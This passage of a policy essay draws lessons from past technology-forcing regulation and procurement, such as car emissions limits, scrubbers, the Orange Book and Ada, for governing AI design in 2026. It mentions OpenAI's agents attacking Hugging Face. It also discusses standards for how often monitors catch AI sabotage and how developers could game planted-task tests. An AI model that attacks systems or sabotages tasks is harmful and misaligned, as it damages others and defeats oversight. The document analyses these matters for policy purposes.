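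*Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) describes California's first attempt to hurry carmakers. A 1963 law required exhaust controls on every new car sold in the state within a year of the state certifying that such controls were practical and affordable. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from independent firms. By August the carmakers had found they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models. They met the limits by adjusting their engines and did not use converters.

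In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. The case ended in a settlement, as Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts.

### The Clean Air Act

A car built in 1970 could emit 4.1 grams of hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) and 34 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. At the end of that year, Congress ordered 90% cuts in both by the 1975 models, to 0.41 and 3.4 grams, and a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would certify models before companies could sell them. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) emphasises that Congress set the standards but did not specify the technology.

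Congress also allowed the EPA to postpone the 1975 limits by one year if companies had tried in good faith and the technology was still unavailable. Volvo and four American companies asked for the extra year in 1972. The evidence was thin. Tests on about 500 vehicles had produced only one car that met both limits, and nobody had driven a car with a complete 1975 system for 50,000 miles. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, therefore had to rely on a prediction:

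emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

Suppose a car emits 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles. At 50,000 miles, it will emit 0.375 grams and pass if the factor is 1.5, but it will emit 0.425 grams and fail if the factor is 1.7. The factor depended on guesses about how much lead would remain in petrol and how well a replacement converter would work. Ruckelshaus concluded that the companies had not shown that the technology was unavailable, and refused the delay.

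The American companies sued, and in February 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., told the EPA administrator to reconsider his refusal to delay the emission standards (*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*). The judges agreed that he could count on technology that was still improving, but they seriously doubted his assumptions. They also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one. About 28% of American workers outside farming depended on the car industry, while one more year of pollution would make a fairly modest difference.

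The judges also saw a risk to Ford, whose converters seemed to be ahead of General Motors'. If Ford prepared to meet the limits and General Motors failed, the EPA would probably relax the limits for everyone at the last minute. Ford would then have spent heavily to make cars that performed worse than its rivals'.

Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay in April 1973 and set two groups of interim limits, with the stricter group for California. He explains in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, 1973) that he meant the California limits to require converters on every passenger car shipped there, about 10% of national sales. Elsewhere, companies could meet the limits on most models without converters. Carmakers would thus learn to mass-produce converters before they needed them on nearly every car.

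| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits, 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limits, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limits, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Volvo test cars, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |

Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. General Motors told Congress that its catalytic converters were ready. By one estimate, it had spent $215 million on the converters, which let its engineers tune engines to use less fuel. Congress kept the interim limits. General Motors put converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75% and Ford on 70%.

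The original limits took much longer. In 1975 the EPA granted another year because of a fear, later found to be mistaken, that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates. President Ford also proposed looser standards, citing fuel economy and health risks from converters, according to a White House summary (1975). In 1977 Congress put off the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981 (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0.

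By then the technology had moved ahead of the political debate. Early converters did not reduce nitrogen oxides. A three-way converter reduces them along with carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, but only if the engine burns air and fuel in a ratio very close to 14.5 to 1. Volvo, Saab, the parts maker Bosch and the catalyst maker Engelhard maintained that ratio with an oxygen sensor and electronic controls. In early 1975 a General Motors vice president had called three-way converters "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California announced that Volvo's test cars had beaten all the original limits and used less fuel than the company's more polluting models. Critics pointed out that California's test was easier than the EPA's and that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles.

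### Why it worked

The law set a measurable target in grams per mile. Emissions depend on how a car is driven and what fuel it uses, so the EPA specified a test. When Engelhard announced in 1972 that a converter had lasted 50,000 miles, Ford objected that Engelhard's test had used lead-free petrol and the wrong driving cycle. Because there was an official procedure, the two sides could argue about particular facts.

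The EPA also knew which companies to regulate, and it didn't have to rely on what they told it. Catalyst makers stood to gain from strict limits and publicly contradicted the automakers, who were their own customers. Engelhard officials claimed that Chrysler stopped buying from them as a punishment, which Chrysler denied.

The penalty was credible because companies could not sell a model that failed certification. Chrysler also feared large recall and warranty costs if converters broke down in use. But the threat was so severe that the judges did not want the EPA to carry it out on doubtful evidence. The EPA could enforce the interim limits without shutting down much of the industry.

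The technology was also feasible. Manufacturers were selling converters for mining machinery in the 1950s, and California had certified three for cars six years before the Act. The remaining work was difficult, but engineers knew what to improve.

An attempt to force safer cars in the same period suggests that a measurable target is not enough. In 1970 the US transport department ordered carmakers to protect people in the front seats automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. The order specified a test, a 30 mph crash with a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall. Although it applied to the same industry, Lee and colleagues describe years of "fits and starts" and changes of course. They report that the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave blamed enforcement, because the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines while the EPA needed Congress to do so. In *Experiments in technology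 forcing* (2007), Gerard and Lave likewise argue that implementation strongly affects the outcome. Lee and colleagues think the enforcement explanation neglects how complex the technology was and how closely carmakers had to work with suppliers.

Congress's emissions limits favoured some designs over others, even though they named no device. Honda had an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, and Chrysler was developing one that burned a thin mixture of fuel and air. Neither could easily meet the strictest proposed limit on nitrogen oxides. Chrysler cut its planned production from 200,000 cars to 65,000, and some observers blamed the regulations. Performance standards for AI would influence design in the same way. A standard based on how well a monitor could read a model's reasoning would favour models that write their reasoning down, while one based on whether inspectors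 could explain every output would favour sparse or concept-based models.

### Scrubbers and the fixed pass mark

In 1977 Congress required most new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from smoke. The scrubbers had to remove 90% of it, or 70% if a plant's emissions were already low. The rule was partly meant to protect miners' jobs, because power companies could otherwise have cut pollution by buying low-sulphur coal from other states.

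In 1990 Congress replaced the 90% rule with tradable permits. A plant needed a permit for each ton it emitted and could sell any it did not use. Popp (2001) compared the two systems in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* by matching patents on sulphur dioxide control with data on 180 scrubbers. Inventors had patented more under the old rule, but those patents lowered the cost of running scrubbers with almost no effect on the share of pollution removed. Patents from the 1990s lowered running costs and also increased the share removed.

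A hypothetical plant burns coal that produces 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. A scrubber that removes 90% lets out 1,000 tons, and one that removes 95% lets out 500. Under the 1977 rule, the better scrubber would have earned its owner nothing extra. Under the new permit system, it would save $50,000 a year with permits at $100 a ton, which was close to their lowest price in the 1990s. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1977 rule, 44% removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. Of those installed in the 1990s under the permit system, 73% removed at least 95%.

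Popp allowed for the price of low-sulphur coal, but other changes between the two periods he compared may explain part of the difference. Permits also let companies cut emissions without installing the scrubbers that the earlier rule had required. In 1995, more than half of the reduction came from switching fuel, mainly to low-sulphur coal.

A fixed pass mark for AI could have the same weakness. If a law required monitors to catch 90% of a model's attempts at sabotage, developers would look for cheaper ways to reach 90% and would have no legal reason to reach 95%. Cheaper compliance would still be useful, because the cost of computing power is one of the main obstacles to OpenAI's sparse models, and a rule that led engineers to reduce that cost would shrink the capability penalty. To keep safety improving, the government would have to reward results above the minimum or raise the minimum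 regularly. Popp notes that if companies expect each improvement to bring a stricter rule, they may decide not to improve.

### A mandate that began with the first sale

A smart gun fires only for an authorised user. In 2002, New Jersey passed a law that would require dealers to sell only smart handguns, with an exception for police. The requirement would begin about three years after an approved smart gun went on sale. According to Fox 29's *Murphy signs bill aimed at making smart guns available*, a gun available anywhere in the country could trigger the requirement.

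Anyone who opposed the mandate therefore had a reason to keep the first smart gun off the market. By 2014 even the law's main sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, thought it was holding the technology back. "That's the exact opposite of what we really intended to do," she said in MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). She offered to repeal the law if the National Rifle Association (NRA) publicly agreed not to obstruct the technology.

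The same year, the state's attorney general examined the Armatix iP1, a pistol that worked only near a special wristwatch. According to NRA-ILA (2023), the NRA's lobbying arm, he ruled that it did not count as a smart gun under the law because anyone could fire it while the watch was in range. *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, published by Giffords, records that the law was on the books from 2003 to 2019 but never took effect. The state then replaced it with a milder rule requiring shops to offer a smart gun for sale once officials approve one.

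It is hard to know how much the law mattered. Some of the people who blamed it were supporters who wanted it changed, and in 2014 engineers in New Jersey were still trying to make the technology reliable. But the law created a perverse incentive, even if the size of its effect is unclear.

California's 1963 law also depended on a product becoming available, and it worked. The state could start the countdown to the mandate by certifying devices from independent firms, and carmakers could not stop those firms from applying. In New Jersey, the countdown depended on someone putting a gun on sale, which opponents could discourage.

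Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes in high-stakes decisions has a similar trigger, since it would apply wherever an interpretable model performed equally well. A company that sold black boxes would therefore have a reason not to develop or publish a good interpretable model. The ban would be less vulnerable to this if university researchers or rival companies could submit models to an official test, as the catalyst makers did in California. It would be much weaker for frontier models, because the few companies that can afford to train one would also face the ban.

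### What AI law requires in 2026

The main laws on frontier AI in Europe and California concern testing, records and reporting. They do not choose an architecture.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems, before they added rules on the underlying models. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to property, and lawyers may read "property" to mean only physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, though it did so anyway.

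A voluntary code of practice tells developers how they can comply. Developers who follow it must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time a model enters the market. According to TNW, the report covers the company's evaluations, its safety measures and outside evaluators' findings, and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Officials could use these samples to check the company's conclusions about how a model behaves. The samples would be less useful for judging its design, because a model that reasons internally and one that reasons in text can give the same answer to the same question. Nothing on TNW's list requires a company to use or avoid a particular architecture.

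The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. LawAI considers it uncertain how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. A company might therefore run a less readable design in its own laboratory without having to tell European officials.

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Large developers must report certain safety incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. They need not report losing control of a model unless someone died or was injured. The governor has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition of a safety incident. Another California law requires companies to publish information about the data they used to train generative AI.

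These laws could help a future mandate by giving officials information about what goes wrong, but the American rule on credit refusals currently puts more pressure on design than any of them.

### Caps on computing power

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* goes much further. It proposes that governments track the computing power used for AI and set hard limits on it, enforced through law and through the chips themselves. Safety standards would also become stricter as a system's capability and risk increased.

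A cap on computing power has some of the strengths of the Clean Air Act. Computing power can be measured, only a few companies use enormous amounts of it, and a limit built into the chips would be hard to ignore. But a cap restricts the computing power that goes into a model rather than the harm the model causes, so it is more like a limit on the size of a car's engine than a limit on its exhaust.

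The relationship between size and danger also changes. LawAI expects that more efficient methods will soon make models trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations more capable than today's best. A cap on training calculations would therefore have to fall every year to keep capability at the same level. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

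A cap that treated every design alike could work against the safer ones. Sparse models like OpenAI's need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones, so under a cap of 10^26 calculations they could do only what an ordinary model does with 10^23 to 10^24. The government could give interpretable designs a higher cap, but it would then need to decide which designs qualified, so the size limit would become a rule about architecture.

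### The case for barring rules on design

Some opponents of AI regulation want Congress to prevent states from making such choices. *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, which the International Center for Law & Economics sent to the White House's science office, proposes a federal law to override state rules on the design, development, training and validation of AI models. States could still enforce general laws against fraud or discrimination. The center, a research organisation, argues that developers can't practically train a different model for each state, so the strictest state would in effect set the rule for the whole country.

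Its broader argument is that waiting has value. Suppose a regulator must choose between two designs, and each is equally likely to be the safer one. Mandating the safer design would bring $10 billion of benefits, and mandating the other would cost $6 billion. If the regulator chooses now, the expected gain is $2 billion. If a year of testing would show which design is safer, the regulator could wait and gain $10 billion, minus the harm done during that year. Waiting is better unless that harm exceeds $8 billion.

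The organisation cites private spaceflight as a case where waiting worked. In 2004 Congress barred most federal passenger safety rules until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to warn passengers of the risks and get their consent, and the aviation authority kept its power to protect the public on the ground. Meanwhile, engineers gained experience that regulators could use to write later standards.

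Design rules can become outdated. American safety standards require a car's brakes to have a foot control, which makes little sense in a car with no driver. General Motors asked for an exemption from such rules for a self-driving car in January 2018. Officials took 15 months to invite public comments, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 before they had made a decision.

The history of the catalytic converter is harder to reconcile with the organisation's proposals. Carmakers knew in 1957 that converters were promising, but 13 years later no ordinary car had one. Testing sped up after Congress set a deadline, because companies then had to find out what would work. The calculation above assumes that someone will spend the year settling the question. If no law rewards AI developers for comparing the safety of different architectures, regulators may learn very little by waiting a year.

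California's role is also an argument against a complete ban on state rules. The EPA used California as a trial market because the state already had the laws and officials to enforce stricter limits. Federal law restricted the states but allowed California to apply for a waiver. Congress could do something similar for AI by overriding most state rules on design and letting one or two large states go first.

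Spaceflight is a weaker precedent for AI than for other risky hobbies because passengers can read the warnings and decline to fly, while AI can harm people who never accepted the risk, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What would replace grams per mile?

The International Center for Law & Economics would like evidence-based performance standards to replace old rules that assume a human operator. Many supporters of AI regulation would also rather require a result than a design, but they would need a unit for measuring that result.

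| Possible unit | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | Inspectors can check it against records | Measures size, and says less about danger as methods improve |
| Opaque serial depth | Officials can calculate it before training | Misses other reasons why a model becomes hard to monitor |
| Share of planted harmful tasks that go uncaught | Measures a result and leaves the design open | Covers only the kinds of harm that testers plant |
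| Serious incidents per year of use | Counts real harm | Arrives too late, and depends on honest reporting |

Redwood Research suggested measuring the share of harmful tasks that go uncaught, which is the closest equivalent to grams per mile for car emissions. A law might allow one in 1,000. To be 95% confident that a model met this limit, a regulator would need to run about 3,000 independent tests without a miss. Running that many tests is affordable for a short computer task, but much less so for one that takes an agent several days.

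The bigger difficulty is that planted tasks differ from one another, whereas a gram of carbon monoxide is the same whichever engine emits it. A monitor might catch every attempt to steal a password but miss an attempt to slip a subtle flaw into a program. The regulator would have to decide how many tasks of each kind to include, and a company could improve its score by focusing on the kinds it expected. Chemists could also explain how exhaust becomes smog, but no one can explain as well how a score on planted tasks relates to the chance of a disaster.

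Even with a good unit, the limit would have to be achievable. Lee and colleagues say that regulators need to understand both the technology they want developed and the industry's capacity to improve it. By that standard, a law requiring fully interpretable frontier models by 2030 would be a gamble, since nobody has built one and the most thorough attempt worked only on small models. Scientist AI is at an even earlier stage, with a safety case but no finished system. Readable reasoning is a better candidate because companies already sell models that have it. A mandate would mostly stop developers from abandoning it.

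A monitoring standard could borrow the EPA's staged approach. The strict limit might apply first to agents that can run code or spend money without approval, and a looser one to everything else. Companies would learn to meet the strict limit on part of their business before it covered all of it. The government would also need to decide on any postponement before developers committed to a design. Otherwise a company that had paid for a more readable model could end up competing against rivals that had not, as the judges feared would happen to Ford.

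## Can government purchasing change which designs get built?

A government can also try to steer design as a customer, without passing a law for the whole industry. The American and British defence ministries tried this with software three times in the 1980s and 1990s. They wanted programs that were more secure or more reliable than those on the market, and twice they asked for formal verification.

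### The Orange Book

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many people at once. This was a problem for armed forces, because a user without security clearance might share a machine with top-secret files. In 1972 a panel of experts told the US Air Force that it was losing $100 million a year because no computer could reliably keep such users out of those files.

At first the Pentagon paid contractors to build secure operating systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how officials decided in the late 1970s to publish security criteria and evaluate commercial products against them, so that agencies could buy the ones that passed. The criteria were published in 1983 as the Orange Book, and a centre inside the National Security Agency evaluated the products. The lowest class, D, was for products with little or no protection.

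| Class | What it added | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | Tighter control of access, and a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on files, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model | 5 |
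| A1 | A demonstration, using approved proof software, that the design follows the model | 4 |

The figures include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product, so the number of different products was smaller.

Even at A1, the proof covered a system's specification, not the program itself. Officials had expected to add a higher class for verified code. But MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that on one early project, trained specialists verified only two to six lines of code a day. The core of one A1 candidate had almost 50,000 statements. If each counted as a line, one specialist would have needed at least 8,000 working days to verify them. Two experts on automated proof, Boyer and Moore, called proving the design alone a "travesty of mathematical proof". Neumann, of the research institute SRI, defended it. He argued that a proof about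 code is worthless if the specification is wrong, so finding flaws in the design brings the quickest benefit.

### Slow evaluations and a cancelled product

Even suppliers who had helped shape the criteria could not predict their ratings. A 1982 draft gave IBM's security product RACF as an example of class C2, but in 1984 the centre rated it C1. According to Lipner, discussion at the time focused on RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no leftover data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the product too much. A competing product included the control and received a C2 rating.

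All such examples had been removed before publication, so evaluators had to interpret general phrases for themselves. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". Evaluators also began to insist on design documents for C2 and B1 products. Suppliers wrote these to satisfy the evaluators, and their own engineers did not use them.

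Evaluation at the top of the scale took years. Developers started work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, in 1984. It received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Neumann complained that by the time evaluators finished with a system, its supplier was three or four versions ahead.

In 1981 Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, began planning an A1 security kernel for its VAX computers, a core that controls every program's access to data. A prototype was running by 1984, but full testing by outside users did not begin until late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared machines to individual workstations. To save time, Digital had also left out support for Ethernet, a common way of connecting computers, and potential users criticised the omission. Export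 controls would probably have prevented many sales, even to close NATO allies. Digital cancelled the product in 1990, although its engineers were confident that it could earn an A1 rating.

Lipner, who said the market was too small, was the Digital manager responsible for that decision and so had a stake in justifying it. Some of his colleagues believed there were enough buyers. But Honeywell had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first A1 system, which sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with a B3 rating, and the company settled for B3.

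MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which proof and evaluation made secure products expensive and out of date, so few people bought them, and low sales raised the price of each copy further. Government agencies made this worse by inviting bids for highly secure systems, then waiving the requirement and buying something cheaper and more modern.

The government had more success with C2, a less demanding class. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information. Most suppliers had their standard operating systems evaluated and sold the same product to everyone. Similar access controls are common today, though Lipner considers it an open question whether suppliers would have added them anyway.

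These ratings also may not have made products much more secure. In the late 1990s, specialists began looking for flaws in commercial software and found that products with official security ratings withstood attack no better than others. In 2014 the body running the American successor to the Orange Book scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. If governments bought only AI models with a certain safety rating, developers might likewise get the rating without making their models much safer.

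### Britain's standard for safety-critical software

The British Ministry of Defence went further than the Pentagon by telling suppliers how to develop their software. Its interim Defence Standard 00-55 covered software whose failure could endanger life, and it promoted formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying programs and proving things about them. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that a consultation would settle how far these methods would be compulsory (Hansard, 1989). The interim standard of April 1991 made them compulsory. Bradley (1993) pointed out in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* that the standard applied to a large and influential part of British industry.

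Engineers disagreed about whether this was wise. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes the standard as an important forum for the fears and hopes of people who worked on such software. The two sides also misrepresented each other. Barroca and McDermid wrote in *Formal Methods* that some supporters claimed formal methods were a complete solution and some critics claimed they were of little or no use, or at least their opponents said they did. Barroca and McDermid also observed that no standard approach yet offered a complete way to develop such systems formally. The ministry had therefore required a technique before its practitioners agreed on how to apply it.

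Suppliers could at least try to meet the whole interim standard on a system with a narrow job. The first system built with that aim advised ships' crews on whether it was safe to operate a helicopter.

In August 1997 the Ministry of Defence replaced the interim version of *Def Stan 00-55*. Escher Technologies, a software company, notes that the new version still called for formal specification and design, along with code analysis and ordinary testing. A new issue of a related standard, 00-56, made the larger change in January 2005. It let suppliers choose their own methods but required them to present a safety case backed by evidence. This made it easier to use commercial components, whose makers had seldom followed a military procedure.

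The new freedom left suppliers unsure what would count as good evidence. According to Escher Technologies, the 2005 standard did not explain in detail how to build a safety case for software, so companies looked to civilian standards or often went back to the old 00-55. The ministry has since published much more guidance, and its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) has a separate part on how to comply. Governments that asked AI developers for safety cases would face the same problem, since no accepted method exists for writing one about a frontier model.

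### The Pentagon's own programming language

The Pentagon also tried to choose the programming language its suppliers used. It developed Ada in the 1970s, and from 1987 it required it for new software, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997). Ada's strict rules catch some mistakes before a program runs.

Ada did well in the market that the Pentagon controlled. Nextgov's *It's Ada vs. the commercial world* (1996) reported that Ada dominated weapons systems and aircraft electronics because engineers still saw it as the most robust and reliable language for them. Elsewhere it remained a minority choice. The National Research Council cited an estimate that 90,000 of the 1.92 million professional programmers in the United States, less than 5%, used Ada. In the Council's review of more than 1,000 mentions of programming languages and tools in newspaper job advertisements,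 fewer than 3% were of Ada, while C and C++ each had more than 23%.

Ada's small share mattered because a programming language becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A Pentagon project that used Ada for a payroll system had to do without many of the tools and trained people that a popular language attracts.

The council recommended keeping the Ada requirement only for weapons and other warfighting software (Nextgov, *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use*, 1996). It reasoned that weapons and popular commercial products often have different basic needs. That amounts to a favourable judgement of Ada's quality where failures are most dangerous. The council also wanted the Pentagon to spend $15 million a year keeping the language up to date.

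The mandate required developers to get a waiver before using another language, but Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) found that no Pentagon official had cracked down on those who never asked for one. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the policy, recommended following the council's advice, and the Pentagon dropped the mandate in 1997. The trade journalist John Keller quoted a software executive who thought this might help Ada, since many engineers disliked the language mainly because they had to use it.

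### How large a customer does a government need to be?

Suppose a supplier will lose all its government business unless it adopts a safer design for every customer. The safer design is slower, so some private customers will leave. If every sale is equally profitable, the supplier gains by adopting the design only if

government share of sales > share of private customers lost × private share of sales

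Suppose a fifth of a supplier's private customers would leave if it adopted the design the government requires. If the government accounts for 25% of sales, the supplier would lose 15% of its sales by adopting the design (20% × 75%) and 25% by refusing, so it adopts the design. If the government accounts for 10%, the supplier would lose 18% by adopting the design (20% × 90%) and 10% by refusing, so it gives up the government's business.

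The history of the Orange Book fits this pattern. A C2 rating drove away few private customers, so even modest government sales made it worthwhile. Commercial buyers had no use for the labels and rules of the higher classes. Banks, for instance, cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to data than about keeping it secret. Suppliers therefore had to build a separate product to sell an A1 system, and government sales were too small to pay for one.

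The Pentagon was long the world's most important single buyer of computers, but governments are much smaller customers for frontier AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would be about 0.3% of this figure. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion the same month.

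Governments would have to spend about $6.5 billion a year with Anthropic alone to account for a tenth of its revenue at the July rate. The contract accounts for 0.3%, and at that share Anthropic would lose money by adopting any design that drove away even 1% of its private customers. That figure leaves out other public spending, and the contract's share was larger when Anthropic signed it because the company was much smaller.

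A developer could build a separate model for the government, as Digital tried to do. That might be affordable if the safer design only changed the scaffolding, for example by removing an agent's ability to spend money without approval. It would cost far more if the government wanted a frontier model with a different architecture. The developer of a sparse model like OpenAI's would have to pay for much more computing power than usual and would have only one customer.

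Any evaluation would also have to be much quicker than Blacker's. A five-year review of a frontier model would end long after its developer had replaced it.

### What American agencies ask of AI suppliers

So far, US purchasing rules for AI have focused on models' outputs. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to apply the order. They must ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of information about the model, help for users, and a way to report biased answers. For some uses, agencies may also ask about training, safety filters and test results. Contracts must let the agency cancel if the supplier refuses to correct a violation.

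Vought, the White House budget director, advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, when possible. An agency that followed this advice could not use most of the interpretability methods that auditors would need. His memo exempts national security systems, though he encourages agencies to apply its principles there too. It expires after two years unless his office decides otherwise. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting officers to put the requirements into their contracts.

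The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, wrote a more detailed clause, then changed some of its terms in response to industry objections. The first draft, of March 2026, included a ban on AI components from outside the United States. The GSA dropped that ban in June and narrowed the clause again in September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final version also replaced most of the language about unbiased AI with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, welcomed that change and called the earlier requirement unworkable both technically and contractually.

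The final clause, which took effect for new GSA solicitations on 19 October, comes closer to a rule about design. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that suppliers must provide commercially reasonable means for people to oversee a model, intervene and trace what it did. A system that goes through intermediate steps, such as reasoning or using tools, must make available to the agency a summary of the steps it records. But the clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. A model that reasoned mostly internally would have less to record, and this requirement would not penalize it for that. The GSA could change that by requiring a minimum result on a monitoring test, such as the one Redwood Research proposed.

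The clause gives one small advantage to fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that contractors need not pass the requirements about foreign control down to these models. Models with only their weights published are not exempt. The exemption rewards openness, which helps outside researchers inspect a model, but it does not favour any architecture.

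### A supplier that refused

The clearest case of a supplier refusing the government's terms is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over safety restrictions. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on using them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused those terms, and in February 2026 the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

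The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their defence work. The GSA also ended an agreement that made Claude available across the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026). The GSA's draft contract terms, issued in March, then extended the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* quotes a provision that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of its supplier's policies.

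The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company challenged it in two courts. A judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks that the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant to whether it posed a risk.

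The dispute shows that a government can cost a supplier more than the value of the government's own contract, because the ban also covered contractors' defence work. Anthropic still did not give in. A government could use the same power to promote safer designs, but the Pentagon used it against Anthropic's safety restrictions. Other developers that want military business now have a reason to leave out any restriction the customer cannot remove.

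### Protected early markets

Purchasing works best where a government is the main customer and needs what the safer design offers. Defence, public hospitals and infrastructure such as power grids are the obvious candidates. A national health service may account for little of the chatbot market but still be the largest buyer of software that decides which patients a doctor sees first. It also has good reason to accept a somewhat less capable system if its doctors can check the system's reasoning.

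Government purchasing could give a new design its first users. As with the subsidies in Arthur's example, the government would have to buy less if it acted before a rival design built a lead. The early purchases would pay for better tools and trained engineers, and the price might then fall far enough for private hospitals to buy the same system.

To avoid the mistakes of the earlier schemes, a health service could promise to buy a fixed number of interpretable triage systems if they passed a published test by a certain date. That promise would give developers more confidence than the Pentagon's requests for A1 systems did. Evaluators would also need a deadline. Hospitals should not be able to quietly waive the requirement when a cheaper opaque system became available. The test would have to use realistic patient cases, so that suppliers could not pass it with paperwork alone.

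Defence is a less dependable customer for safer AI than its history suggests. The Pentagon paid for much of the early work on secure computing, and later for verified software through DARPA's HACMS programme. But in 2026 it cut off an AI supplier for restricting what the supplier's model would do. Health and infrastructure agencies may be better partners, though they usually have less money for unproven technology.

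Even a successful early market may stay small. Ada survived in weapons and aircraft while the rest of the industry wrote in C. By 2014, an updated version of SCOMP was the only one of the Orange Book's high-security systems still on sale. Hospitals could likewise run interpretable models for decades without changing how developers build frontier models.

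## Can public research funding change which designs succeed?

A health service can promise to buy a safer system only if somebody is close to building one. Research money can pay for earlier work, when a design has supporters but no customers. Public money also helped the light-water reactor, now the standard type in nuclear power stations, beat competing designs.

### From submarines to power stations

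A reactor needs something to carry heat away from the fuel, and most types also need something to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Their early rivals mostly used either gas and graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

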